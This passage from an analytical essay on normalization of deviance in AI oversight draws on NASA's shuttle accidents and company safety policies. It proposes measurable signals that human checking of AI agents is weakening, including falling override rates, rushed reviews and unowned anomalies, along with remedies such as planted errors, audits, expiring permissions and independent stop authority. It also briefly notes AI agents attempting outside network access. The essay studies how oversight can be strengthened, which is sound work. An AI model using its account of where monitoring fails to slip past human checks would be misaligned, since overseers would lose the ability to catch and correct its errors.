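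Under the test, this revision would count as normalization because the stated reason is competition, but under the four conditions it would not. The new policy still sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, alongside the more modest measures it promises to take alone. The company has openly decided that it can't meet the higher standard by itself, which is different from believing that a lower one is safe. It has also promised to follow the stricter recommendations where it is confident that its competitors are doing so. Other developers may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises, but later readers can still compare Anthropic's conduct with the higher standard.

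Timing alone is poor evidence of whether a revision followed safety evidence or a rival's release. If rivals release notable models at random, averaging one a month, any given date has a 63 percent chance of falling within a month after a release. New laws complicate the test further, because a revision made for a regulator may follow neither safety evidence nor rivals. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI published a separate governance framework written around specific regulatory obligations.

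### The pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence against simple drift is that OpenAI has stopped some of its own work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI immediately paused its most advanced models in research computing clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then restarted the work case by case. The company later halted one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold.

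The company also extended its monitoring to all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it estimated would add roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. A company that had come to see its agents' behaviour as normal probably wouldn't accept that expense.

OpenAI had another reason besides the attack. On August 7, it determined that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "critical" level for hacking ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at that level needs safeguards during development, even if the company never releases it. So OpenAI acted on a threshold it had set in advance, even though this meant a considerable sacrifice, which is what Barkett and colleagues would expect from learning.

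But the attack was public, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that AI companies were under increased scrutiny. OpenAI had let the tests continue in May and June, when the signs were ambiguous and nobody outside the company knew about them. NASA had similarly halted flights for clear dangers but not for ambiguous damage.

Millar (2026) reports in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, partly because AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call. Under drift theory, leaders facing strong competition should grow more comfortable with the risk, so their public warning counts somewhat against the theory.

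The call, though, came days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned over the industry's attitude to safety, and Anthropic had disclosed its own security incidents that summer. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what the companies stood to gain from such warnings. A company also gives up much less by asking for a slowdown than by halting its own training, so asking is weaker evidence of how its staff judge risk.

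Barkett and colleagues anticipated part of this counter-evidence. They grant that AI developers are far more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing were, but argue that awareness won't prevent normalization while the organizational structures that cause it remain. They admit this is easier to assert than to verify. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts offers one way to check it. The theory predicts that after enough alerts without visible harm, staff will accept weaker evidence for calling an alert a false positive. OpenAI could look for this change in its own records without waiting for an accident.

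## Which organizational signals come before drift?

OpenAI keeps records of its alerts, so it could check whether its staff accept weaker evidence over time. Other organizations that run AI keep records too, and these might contain leading indicators, which are measurements that change before an accident, while there is still time to act. Industries such as oil, healthcare and rail have used the idea of normalization of deviance for longer than AI developers have, so their research is a reasonable place to look for them.

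### What other industries found

Barkett and colleagues rely on a 2023 review of 33 studies by Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 and found 147 papers after removing duplicates. They kept those that applied the idea to safety in a high-risk industry, but left out papers that discussed only the space shuttle. Fourteen of the 33 studies covered healthcare and nine covered energy or process industries such as chemicals. The other ten covered rail, aviation, firefighting, food processing and industry in general.

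The first author then marked every passage about normalization and, after discussion with the team, sorted them into seven recurring factors:

- risk normalization, in which people get used to a hazard
- production pressure
- procedures or workplaces that make a rule hard to follow
- leadership
- culture
- a lack of negative consequences when people deviate
- how the organization responds to early warnings

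Risk normalization appeared in eight of the nine energy and process papers but only three of the 14 healthcare papers, whereas 11 of the healthcare papers discussed production pressure. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that the tendency in medicine to blame individuals may hide risk normalization. If so, risk normalization could be much harder to detect in a hospital than in a refinery.

Several studies suggest warning signs an organization could watch for. Train drivers on some routes pass cautionary signals for the whole journey and have largely stopped treating them as warnings. In one hospital, the online incident reporting system was so awkward and slow that staff left recurring problems unreported. Other papers argue that a new safeguard can make people feel safe enough to skip the old ones, so an AI team that adds an automated monitor should check whether human review becomes less careful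 afterwards.

This research is weak evidence of prediction, though. Thirteen of the 33 papers were conceptual articles, and most of the others analysed past accidents, insurance claims or single cases. A few researchers interviewed people or watched them work. Judging by the review's list of study types, none measured a signal across many organizations and then tracked which ones had accidents. Sedlar and colleagues call their model "preliminary and untested" and acknowledge that using a single coder may have made the results more subjective.

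In the review, a 2013 analysis of NASA's records by Dillon, Tinsley and others comes closest to identifying a leading indicator. They counted the anomalies that staff reported on each shuttle mission and found that reports declined in the years before both the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents. They thought staff had probably come to accept the anomalies instead of fixing them. NASA could have tracked this number at the time. But reports would also decline if engineers were steadily fixing faults, and the researchers already knew when the accidents had happened.

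### Five patterns from the *Columbia* accident

David Woods, an ergonomics researcher at Ohio State University, had studied decisions in nuclear plants, cockpits and space mission control for 24 years when he testified about *Columbia* in October 2003. In his statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Future of NASA* (2003), he described five patterns that he had also seen in other accidents:

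1. **Defences erode under production pressure.** NASA came to treat damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles as something that delayed the next launch, and no longer as a danger in flight.
2. **Past success becomes a reason for confidence.** People take the absence of failure as a sign that there is no hazard or that their precautions work.
3. **Nobody sees the whole problem.** Different people held parts of the analysis of the foam strike, and no one had a complete view that included its gaps.
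4. **Assessments stay the same as evidence arrives.** Woods had first studied this in nuclear emergencies, where operators found it hard to give up a diagnosis that had once been plausible.
5. **Communication breaks down between units.** The engineers could not get firm evidence about the damage, and the managers saw a maintenance issue, which left what Woods called an "anomaly in limbo".

He also described "distancing through differencing", a habit that makes the second and fourth patterns worse. People read about an incident elsewhere, notice how their own work differs, and conclude that the incident has no lesson for them. Sometimes the difference is real. For example, a company has less to learn from the attack on Hugging Face if it has tested its agents and confirmed that they have no internet access.

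Woods thought a safety group's critical job was to monitor the organization itself and detect when it was closer to the safety boundary than it realized. He warned that managers who feel threatened by such a group may keep it busy "tabulating irrelevant counts". This is a serious risk for any list of signals, because the easiest things to count may have little to do with safety.

Chemical companies also had to turn these lessons into something they could observe. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) produced a guide for them, *Self evaluation tool*, which organizes lessons from *Columbia* under themes such as "maintaining a sense of vulnerability". Its companion paper, *Learning from Columbia accident investigation*, points out that NASA still treated its past performance as a predictor of success despite significant cuts in budget and staff.

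### Signals in an AI deployment

Writers on AI oversight have begun to propose their own signals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviews take, how often people disagree with the agent, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, warns of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Erpenbach argues in *Board Oversight of AI* that a system can keep its approval while its job changes.

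The table combines these proposals with the accident research. Every signal can also have a harmless cause, so the table pairs each one with a measurement that helps distinguish that cause from drift.

| Signal to measure | Innocent explanation | Evidence behind it | Companion measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checking:** median time per review falls | Better tools or simpler cases | Mitchell and colleagues propose it; in Dissanayake's experiment, people spent less time on tasks where they missed a defect | Review time for easy and hard cases separately |
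| **Checking:** override rate falls | The agent makes fewer errors | Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command less often late in a session | Errors in a random sample of approved outputs |
| **Checking:** share auto-approved rises | The organization tested low-risk tasks and released them from review | Anthropic's usage data, which do not show harm | Error rate and possible damage among auto-approved actions |
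| **People:** more systems or requests per overseer | Agents need less help | Reviewers' load doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied, and more of them approved without comment | Waiting time and minutes available per request |
| **People:** safety posts stay unfilled | Another team has taken over the work | NASA's staff cuts, which AIChE lists among the background to *Columbia* | Safety duties with no named person, and overdue tasks |
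| **Anomalies:** more alerts closed without a cause | A new detector produces false alarms | OpenAI's June alert; train drivers who discount cautionary signals | A second investigation of a random sample of closed alerts |
| **Anomalies:** exceptions renewed again and again | The permanent fix takes a long time | The shuttle's repeated launch waivers | New evidence since the last renewal |
| **Anomalies:** fewer anomaly reports | Engineers fixed the faults | Shuttle records before both accidents, described by Sedlar and colleagues | A count of the same events in the raw logs |
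| **Scope:** new uses under an old approval | The new use carries no more risk | Erpenbach's examples, without measurements | Decisions the system now influences, compared with those in the approval |
| **Argument:** people urging caution must prove danger | The case for safety is already strong | The eve of the *Challenger* launch | What happened in past disputes when the evidence was inconclusive |

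With this many signals, some will move for harmless reasons. If each of the ten has an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm in any quarter, there will be at least one in about 65 percent of quarters. A manager who fully investigates every alarm will soon stop taking them seriously, as the train drivers did. It is more practical to check the companion measurement first and investigate if that has changed too.

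### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

When a reviewer rejects or corrects an AI system's output, the organization can count it as an override. If reviewers never reject a correct output, then:

override rate = error rate × share of errors caught

The organization observes only the number on the left. A fall could come from either of the numbers on the right, or from both. In this invented example, an agent produces 10,000 outputs a month and the override rate drops from 4 to 2 percent:

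| What changed | Errors | Errors overridden | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| The agent makes half as many errors | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| Reviewers catch half as many errors | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| The agent improves somewhat and reviewers catch less | 350 | 200 | 150 |

The monthly report would show 200 overrides in all three later cases. In the last case, the agent has improved, but 50% more errors reach customers. This is probably common, because people have good reason to relax when an agent improves.

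Reviewers may also notice an error and approve the output anyway. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding should not harm reviewers' careers "under a throughput metric", meaning a target for the number of cases they finish. Suppose a claims handler has to close 60 cases a day, and an override takes 15 minutes to justify while an approval takes one click. On a busy afternoon, the handler may let a small error pass. The numbers would match the third row of the table, but training handlers to pay attention would not help, because they already notice the errors.

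*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high override rate isn't necessarily good either, and recommends that organizations also review individual cases. If the reviewers had initially also rejected 2 percent of the 9,500 correct outputs, they would have made 190 more overrides, bringing the total rate to 5.9 percent. Better instructions could then prevent those mistaken rejections, cutting overrides by nearly a third without letting through any more errors.

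A second reviewer can help separate these cases by checking a random sample of the outputs that the original reviewers approved. At an override rate of 2 percent, there are 9,800 approved outputs. If the agent improved, 50 of them contain errors, and a sample of 200 would include about one. If the reviewers became less careful, 300 contain errors, and the sample would include about six. Assuming the second reviewer catches every error, the chance of finding at least four is about 2 percent in the first case and 86 percent in the second.

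The mixed case is harder to detect. The same sample would contain about three errors, and four or more only 37 percent of the time, so the organization would need a larger sample or several months of results. It could also plant known errors among the outputs to measure directly what share is caught.

### What an approval log leaves out

An approval log usually records who approved an output and when. The entry looks the same whether the person spent an hour on the output or never opened it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) adds that a record of human acceptance doesn't establish that the accepted work is correct. It cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. A company that adds explanations to its agent might therefore see approvals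 rise and wrongly conclude that the agent has improved.

Software can record whether a reviewer opened the document and how long it stayed open, as well as the final approval. A short time can show that the reviewer didn't read it properly. If a contract takes at least ten minutes to read and the median approval comes after 40 seconds, at least half of the approvals came from people who hadn't read it in full. A long time is weaker evidence of a proper review, since people leave documents open while they do other things.

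Mitchell and colleagues suggest making review times more useful by checking whether they fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether they rise when the agent's work is more complex. In a hypothetical software team, reviewers might spend three minutes on a change of 20 lines and four minutes on a change of 400. The average of three and a half minutes could look acceptable, but the large changes get a fifteenth as much time per line. Some of that difference may be sensible if the large changes consist mostly of routine files, so a manager would need to look at a few before drawing a conclusion.

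They also propose counting how often reviewers ask for additional information in high-stakes cases. If a reviewer used to request the original invoice for large claims and now never does, they have probably changed how they review, even if the approval rate is steady. The agent may instead have started attaching the invoice automatically.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements have drawbacks. They are a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge staff rather than the oversight process. They are also subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. If the company sets a minimum of five minutes per review, reviews will last five minutes, but in some of them the reviewer will just wait for the time to pass.

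Records can be plentiful and still lack what a checker needs. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 AI systems that carry out parts of scientific research. Of these, 83 percent came with published code, but only 38 percent came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Similarly, an organization may find after an incident that it has thousands of approvals but no copy of what the reviewers saw.

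Complaint counts have a similar weakness. *Just AI Governance* warns against judging an appeals process by the number of cases it receives, because people may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences. A team that has cut its own reviews and relies on complaints should check whether users can tell when something has gone wrong and know where to report it.

### When overseers run out of time

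Staffing signals have an advantage over measurements of attention because an organization can calculate the workload before anybody's behaviour changes. Suppose each agent needs a decision from its overseer about once an hour, and a proper decision takes three minutes. Ten agents take up half of one overseer's time, and twenty take up all of it. With more than twenty, requests arrive faster than one person can handle them.

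Delays become a problem well before that point. The simplest queueing formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that decisions vary in length, and that agents continue with other work while they wait. If *u* is the share of the overseer's time in use, then:

average wait = 3 minutes × *u* / (1 − *u*)

With ten agents, *u* is 0.5 and the average wait is three minutes. With 18 agents, *u* is 0.9 and the average wait is 27 minutes, nine times as long. Most overseers would keep the queue from growing like that by deciding faster, approving groups of requests together or asking for permission to auto-approve the simplest ones. A rise in the number of agents per overseer could therefore be an earlier signal than the fall in review time.

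*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026) cites research showing that people who supervise automated systems intervene less effectively when their workload is high. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate them. Most of those systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, so more steps between interventions would be another sign that people are checking less.

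No single ratio of agents to overseers is safe for every system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes a test of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 percent, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases and the other 29.6 percent, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. One likely reason is that some systems are better at indicating which of their answers are doubtful. An organization that replaces its model with an equally accurate one could therefore find that it no longer has enough reviewers.

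Unfilled safety posts are hard to interpret as a sign of drift. A company may leave a post empty because it can't find a qualified person, or because it has given the work to somebody else. The number of vacancies doesn't distinguish these cases from neglect, but a list of who now performs each post's duties does. For example, if nobody can name the person who now reads the weekly alert summary, probably nobody reads it.

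### Anomalies that stop counting

Shuttle anomaly reports declined, but any count that depends on people's judgement can fall either because fewer odd things happen or because people no longer consider them odd. Sedlar and colleagues report that NASA downgraded the loss of foam from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item" only months before *Columbia*'s last flight. Yet debris had struck the shuttle an average of more than 100 times per mission over 111 successful landings, according to a presentation by the US Department of Energy. The change of label would not have affected a count of strikes.

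AI systems make this comparison easier than it was for NASA, because they often leave detailed logs. When a team launches a system, it can write down what counts as an anomaly, such as an agent trying to reach an outside address, and then search the logs for it every month. If attempts hold steady at 40 a month while staff report ten, then five, then none, staff have started to let more of them go unreported. The search will miss kinds of anomaly that nobody described at launch.

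Alerts closed without an identified cause need a similar check. Suppose a security team receives 1,000 alerts a month, and the number it closes without finding a cause rises from 100 to 400. The team might have installed a noisy new detector, or it might have started closing alerts as soon as the system recovers. To find out, a second person could investigate a random sample of 50 of the 400. Even if all 50 are harmless, by the rule of three, up to 6 percent of the other 350, or 21 alerts a month, could still be real. These may include the cases that matter most, so the team should examine the most serious alerts separately, however few they are.

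Exceptions to a rule are easier to track because somebody has to approve them. A 30-day exception that a manager has renewed eleven times has in practice been the rule for a year. A long repair is a legitimate reason to renew, so the age of an exception proves little by itself. The organization is still managing the risk if each renewal request includes something learned since the last one, such as a test result or progress on the repair. If the requests cite only the previous approval and the lack of incidents since then, the organization is repeating what NASA's reviewers did in 1985.

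Woods's "anomaly in limbo" suggests one more measurement, the number of days a reported anomaly goes without an owner. OpenAI's message board might have stood out on a list of unowned anomalies between May and July. But the measurement works only if the team that finds an anomaly adds it to the list instead of leaving it in a chat message.

### An old approval for a new job

Erpenbach argued on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog in July 2026 that a system's role can change without leaving a trace in the approval process. A tool approved to support a decision may end up making it, because staff defer to the tool and sign off as a formality. Staff may rank or screen documents with a model that was approved for summarizing them. A provider's routine update may change how the system behaves while the company's register still lists the original approval.

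For example, a company might approve an AI tool in January to summarize job applications, on the understanding that a recruiter reads every summary. In June the company advertises a popular job and gets 300 applications. A recruiter asks the tool to pick the best ten, reads only those, and does the same for the next vacancy. For the first job alone, 290 people were rejected without human review. The tool still has the same name, owner and approval as in January, and an audit would find its summaries as accurate as before.

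A company can use this signal only if the approval describes how the AI will be used. The new practice clearly departs from an approval for "summaries for recruiters, who read all of them", but if the approval only names the product, the company has nothing to compare the practice with.

To apply it, a company needs to know which decisions the system currently influences. Technical documentation rarely shows this. Usage logs can reveal new departments using the system, new types of request or newly connected software. Interviews are probably better for finding changes in how much people rely on the system, because a recruiter's request for a summary looks the same in the log whether or not the recruiter then reads the application.

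Erpenbach thinks important model updates, changes of provider and connections to other tools should count as events that may reopen an approval. The essay offers no data on how often roles change or how often this leads to harm. Some new uses are safer than the old one, such as drafting text that a specialist will rewrite. The signal shows only that the old approval no longer covers the work, so somebody still has to judge the risk.

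### Who has to prove what

Barkett and colleagues argue that production pressure gradually shifts the burden of proof onto those who urge caution. They believe this has already happened at AI companies, where people arguing for caution must overcome those arguing for speed. They cite other authors' work rather than a count of decisions, so their claim about AI companies remains an impression. The *Challenger* telephone conference does show that such a shift can occur.

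An organization could test the claim on itself by collecting its last 20 release decisions in which somebody objected on safety grounds. For each, it would record who had to supply evidence and what happened when the evidence was inconclusive. The inconclusive cases are the most useful, because strong evidence should settle the decision whether the organization requires proof of safety or proof of danger. If the release went ahead in nine out of ten of them, the organization in effect requires proof of danger, even if its written policy is different. Having someone outside the release team classify the cases would help, since people tend to remember their own decisions as better supported than they were.

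It is reasonable to ask an objector for some explanation, because a company that stopped for every vague worry would release nothing. After months of successful tests, a new objection should also meet a higher standard of proof than on the first day. How the standard changes over time, and between quiet weeks and the weeks before a deadline, is therefore more informative than how high it is. Woods observed that investment in safety matters most when an organization has the fewest resources to spare for it. If objections lead to a test in a quiet week but not in the last week before a launch, the standard of proof has probably risen because of the deadline.

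A drop in objections can mislead in the same way as a drop in the override rate. Staff may have fewer concerns, or they may have learned that raising them achieves nothing. Several papers in Sedlar's review describe workers who played down problems because they feared punishment or doubted that anything would change. Anonymous surveys can reveal concerns that people don't raise, at least when staff believe the survey is anonymous.

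### How well tested are these signals?

None of the studies used for the table followed a group of AI deployments from a signal to an accident, so none of the ten signals is a validated leading indicator for AI. The evidence for them varies, however.

Investigators and researchers found the decline in anomaly reports, the repeated waivers, the staff cuts and the reversed burden of proof by looking back at NASA's accidents. People noticed some of these signals before *Columbia*. AIChE's *Columbia Case History* refers to audits between the two accidents that repeatedly criticized NASA's "can do" attitude. Woods told the senators that a March 2000 report on the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter had described managers accepting increasingly risky decisions under pressure. Such warnings are better evidence than a diagnosis after the fact. But auditors criticize many organizations that never have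 a disaster, and nobody seems to have counted how often such criticism proves right.

The evidence for the checking signals and for workload comes from experiments and usage data on how people behave. It links long sessions, high workloads and short reviews to missed errors or less scrutiny, but not to accidents. The remaining signals, such as alerts closed without an identified cause and new uses under an old approval, are inferences for AI from single cases or from argument.

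Serious accidents are rare, which partly explains this lack of validation. Suppose 1 percent of ordinary deployments have a serious accident in a given year, and the rate is 2 percent where a particular signal is present. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 deployments in each group for a year. They would also need every organization to measure the signal the same way and report its accidents honestly.

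Missed errors are much more common than serious accidents, so studying them takes far less data. If reviewers miss 20 percent of errors in teams without an organizational signal and 40 percent in teams with it, about 80 known errors from each group would be enough to detect the difference, provided the errors are independent. A company with several AI teams could collect that many in a few months. The result would show whether the signal predicts poorer checking, but not whether poorer checking leads to a serious accident, because the errors reviewers miss every week may have different causes from the one that eventually does great harm.

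## What slows or reverses drift?

Measuring a decline in checking is useful only if someone then restores the checks and maintains them. NASA restored many checks after the *Challenger* accident but had lost much of the benefit by 2003, when investigators of a second shuttle accident traced what had happened to the reforms.

### How NASA's reforms faded

In 1986 the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident complained of a "silent" safety programme and recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created a headquarters office that July. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the office never received direct authority, and that safety staff at NASA's centres still got their funding from the programmes they oversaw. Government auditors had pointed out this funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it.

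In 1996 NASA began handing most shuttle work to a single contractor. The agency lost much of its own safety expertise and dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. An advisory panel reviewed the change that November and found no unacceptable new risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team warned that the programme was using past success to justify taking more risk.

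One reform even contributed to the next deviation. After *Challenger*, NASA began labeling a problem "in-family" if it fell within the agency's engineering experience, so that staff could concentrate on unfamiliar problems. The shuttle's design made no allowance for insulating foam breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the vehicle, but this happened so often that NASA came to treat foam strikes as in-family. Each strike that the shuttle survived added to that experience, so the category grew to include larger strikes.

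In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off a ramp on the tank and damaged a booster. Managers downgraded this loss to an "action item". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they first set the deadline for a fix after the next flight, then moved it to after the following flight, which was *Columbia*'s.

*Columbia* launched on January 16, 2003, and 82 seconds later foam from the same ramp hit its left wing. Engineers at several centres began analysing the strike without orders, and some asked the Defense Department for pictures of the wing. Managers cancelled the first request because it had not gone through the proper channels. They then asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for pictures, although the engineers needed the pictures to judge how serious the damage was. As on the eve of the *Challenger* launch, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.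 On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

The reforms may have helped, since 87 missions passed between the accidents, compared with 24 before the first. But two accidents are too few to tell. The board also thought that the sheer number of changes after *Challenger* had made people more confident that the shuttle was safe. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the board had no confidence that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. Measures against drift therefore have to keep working after that vigilance fades.

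### Planting errors

An organization can mix known errors into real work and count how many its reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for people who oversee AI agents, and suggest that a reviewer who misses an error could take a break, switch tasks or be retrained.

Airports have used the method for years. In a technique called threat image projection, their X-ray systems insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into scans of real bags, usually 1 to 4 percent of them. When a screener reports something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. In the European Union, screeners who find too few of the planted images have to take extra training.

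Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one airport over four years. Screeners' scores predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that planted items measure how well screeners detect real ones.

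A single screener's score is noisy, though, because some images are much harder than others. Buser and colleagues estimated its reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance. Reliability reached about 0.7 after 100 images, provided that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. For *k* times as many images, the standard formula is:

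reliability = (*k* × 0.7) / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.7)

They advise a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for the individual, which takes about 170 images. Someone who reviews 50 AI outputs a day, 3 percent of them with planted errors, would need more than five months to see 170 planted errors. But ten such reviewers together see 100 in about seven working days. If they catch 80, the team's true catch rate is probably within eight percentage points of 80 percent. Planted errors are therefore much better for monitoring a team than for judging one person.

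Planted items can also improve attention, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, the students found 68.0 percent of the real targets without planted ones and 75.6 percent with them. In another, they searched for two different letters, and planting only one of them did not improve detection of the other. An insurer that plants only wrong totals may therefore help its reviewers find wrong totals without helping them notice mismatched dates.

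Recent trials with AI have mostly measured performance once, not over months. In *EduPanel* (2026), human experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 percent of four-point errors but only 29 percent of two-point errors.

Whether reviewers correct an error also depends on who they think made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark, which was labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers who took part were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark when they thought an AI system had given it. A company that wants a realistic catch rate should therefore make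 its planted errors look like the AI system's own work.

AI models that review other work can take the same test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that objected to nearly everything could have scored well. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem by also giving the systems a copy of each paper without the planted errors.

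Planted errors become less useful as tests if people learn to recognize them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners thought 34 percent had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. An AI team can reduce this problem by planting real errors from its own past and regularly changing which ones it uses. It also has to remove any planted error that reviewers miss, or a false invoice, for example, will reach the payment system.

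### Audits with a fixed minimum

A random audit can find problems that nobody thought to test for with planted errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies examine randomly selected outputs from AI systems that do research and development. For each level of severity, the companies would report the share of outputs with defects and how long people took to discover them. They would also record whether a person had reviewed each output, so the results could show a decline in human review as well as in quality.

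The minimum should include a fixed number of audits as well as a percentage. By the rule of three, 300 randomly chosen outputs without an error put the upper limit on the error rate at 1 percent, whether the team handles 3,000 or 300,000 outputs a month. A 2 percent sample gives 200 audits in a month with 10,000 outputs but only ten in a month with 500. Ten audits without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26 percent.

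A minimum level of checking slows drift only if the manager who pays for the audits can't lower it alone. In the invented example, nothing stopped the claims manager from cutting the sample. NASA's mandatory inspections were also a minimum, and the agency removed them in bulk while trying to save money. Requiring approval from someone outside the team would not prevent every reduction, but the approver could at least ask what evidence supports it.

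Auditors can become careless too, so their sample should include a few planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions, which is harder to do inattentively than just reading the summary.

### Permissions that run out

When an exception has an expiry date, anyone who wants to keep it has to get it renewed. For example, a team might let an agent change a live system without approval for 30 days to clear a backlog. On day 31 the approval prompt returns automatically unless someone outside the team has renewed the exception based on new evidence.

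The important part of a deadline is what happens by default when it passes. NASA had a deadline for fixing the foam, but managers moved it and flights continued, so missing it had no consequences for them. If the rule had barred launches after that date without a fix, managers would have had to justify each launch.

No controlled comparison supports expiry dates on exceptions as a remedy for drift, and renewal can become a formality. A company with 40 exceptions that expire monthly must make 480 renewal decisions a year, and whoever makes them will probably start renewing by habit. Having the less dangerous exceptions expire quarterly, and limiting the number of renewals, would leave more time for each decision.

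The same idea applies to a system's original approval. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case that names the model version, the tools and the type of task lapses when any of them changes. Barkett and colleagues recommend that each more capable generation of AI have its own evidence of safety, independent of how earlier generations performed. They also recommend holding a "pre-mortem" before a release, in which staff imagine that the release has failed and work out which decisions could have led to the failure.

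In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) applies a similar principle to permissions, widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, based only on evidence from that class. Six months of good documentation edits would justify giving the agent more freedom to edit documentation, but no more freedom to delete a database.

Developers now update models so often that writing a full safety case each time could be impractical. A team under that pressure will probably copy the last safety case and change the version number, which is close to what NASA's reviewers did when they cited earlier reviews. A more sustainable approach would be to rerun a fixed set of tests after small updates and write a new case for a new model, tool or use. The team should decide in advance what counts as a small update, since people facing a deadline will be tempted to call every update small.

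### The authority to stop

An audit or a safety case achieves little if nobody can act on a bad result. In 2002, before *Columbia*'s last flight, a task force proposed that a shuttle launch require three "keys", held by NASA, the contractor and an independent safety group. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered the proposal imperfect but agreed that an independent group needed the power to stop a launch. It also recommended a separate engineering authority to control technical requirements and waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as Warwick reported.

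Barkett and colleagues propose that AI companies have a safety organization that can delay or halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. Objections would receive a written answer and could go to people outside that chain of management. Judging by NASA's safety offices, the organization's funding matters as much as whom it reports to.

A decision to stop also has to be technically enforced. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the software runs anyway, from a gate, which prevents the software from running. A company can test its gate by submitting a harmless change, having the reviewer reject it, and checking whether it still goes live.

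There is some evidence that independence can last. The board compared NASA with three organizations that had managed high risks successfully. One was the submarine safety programme the US Navy set up after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. The programme keeps technical and safety authority separate from the managers responsible for schedules, and the Navy has not lost a submarine certified under it. But the board chose these organizations because they had succeeded, so the comparison can't show how often independent authority fails. The Navy also doesn't face the pressure that AI developers face from competitors' upcoming releases.

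An independent office can weaken even if it still formally exists. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that some people at NASA held more than one safety post, and at least one held three, which hid how few safety staff there were.

### Reporting without blame

Many near misses are visible only to the person who made the mistake, who has good reason to keep quiet. Barkett and colleagues recommend an AI version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the United States created in 1976. Two years earlier, an airliner had hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks before, but the warning had not spread beyond that airline.

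NASA runs the system for the aviation regulator, so pilots don't send reports to the agency that could punish them. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, except for crimes and accidents. The system is confidential, although Barkett and colleagues call such systems anonymous. Reporters give their names, which lets analysts call them with questions before removing anything that identifies them.

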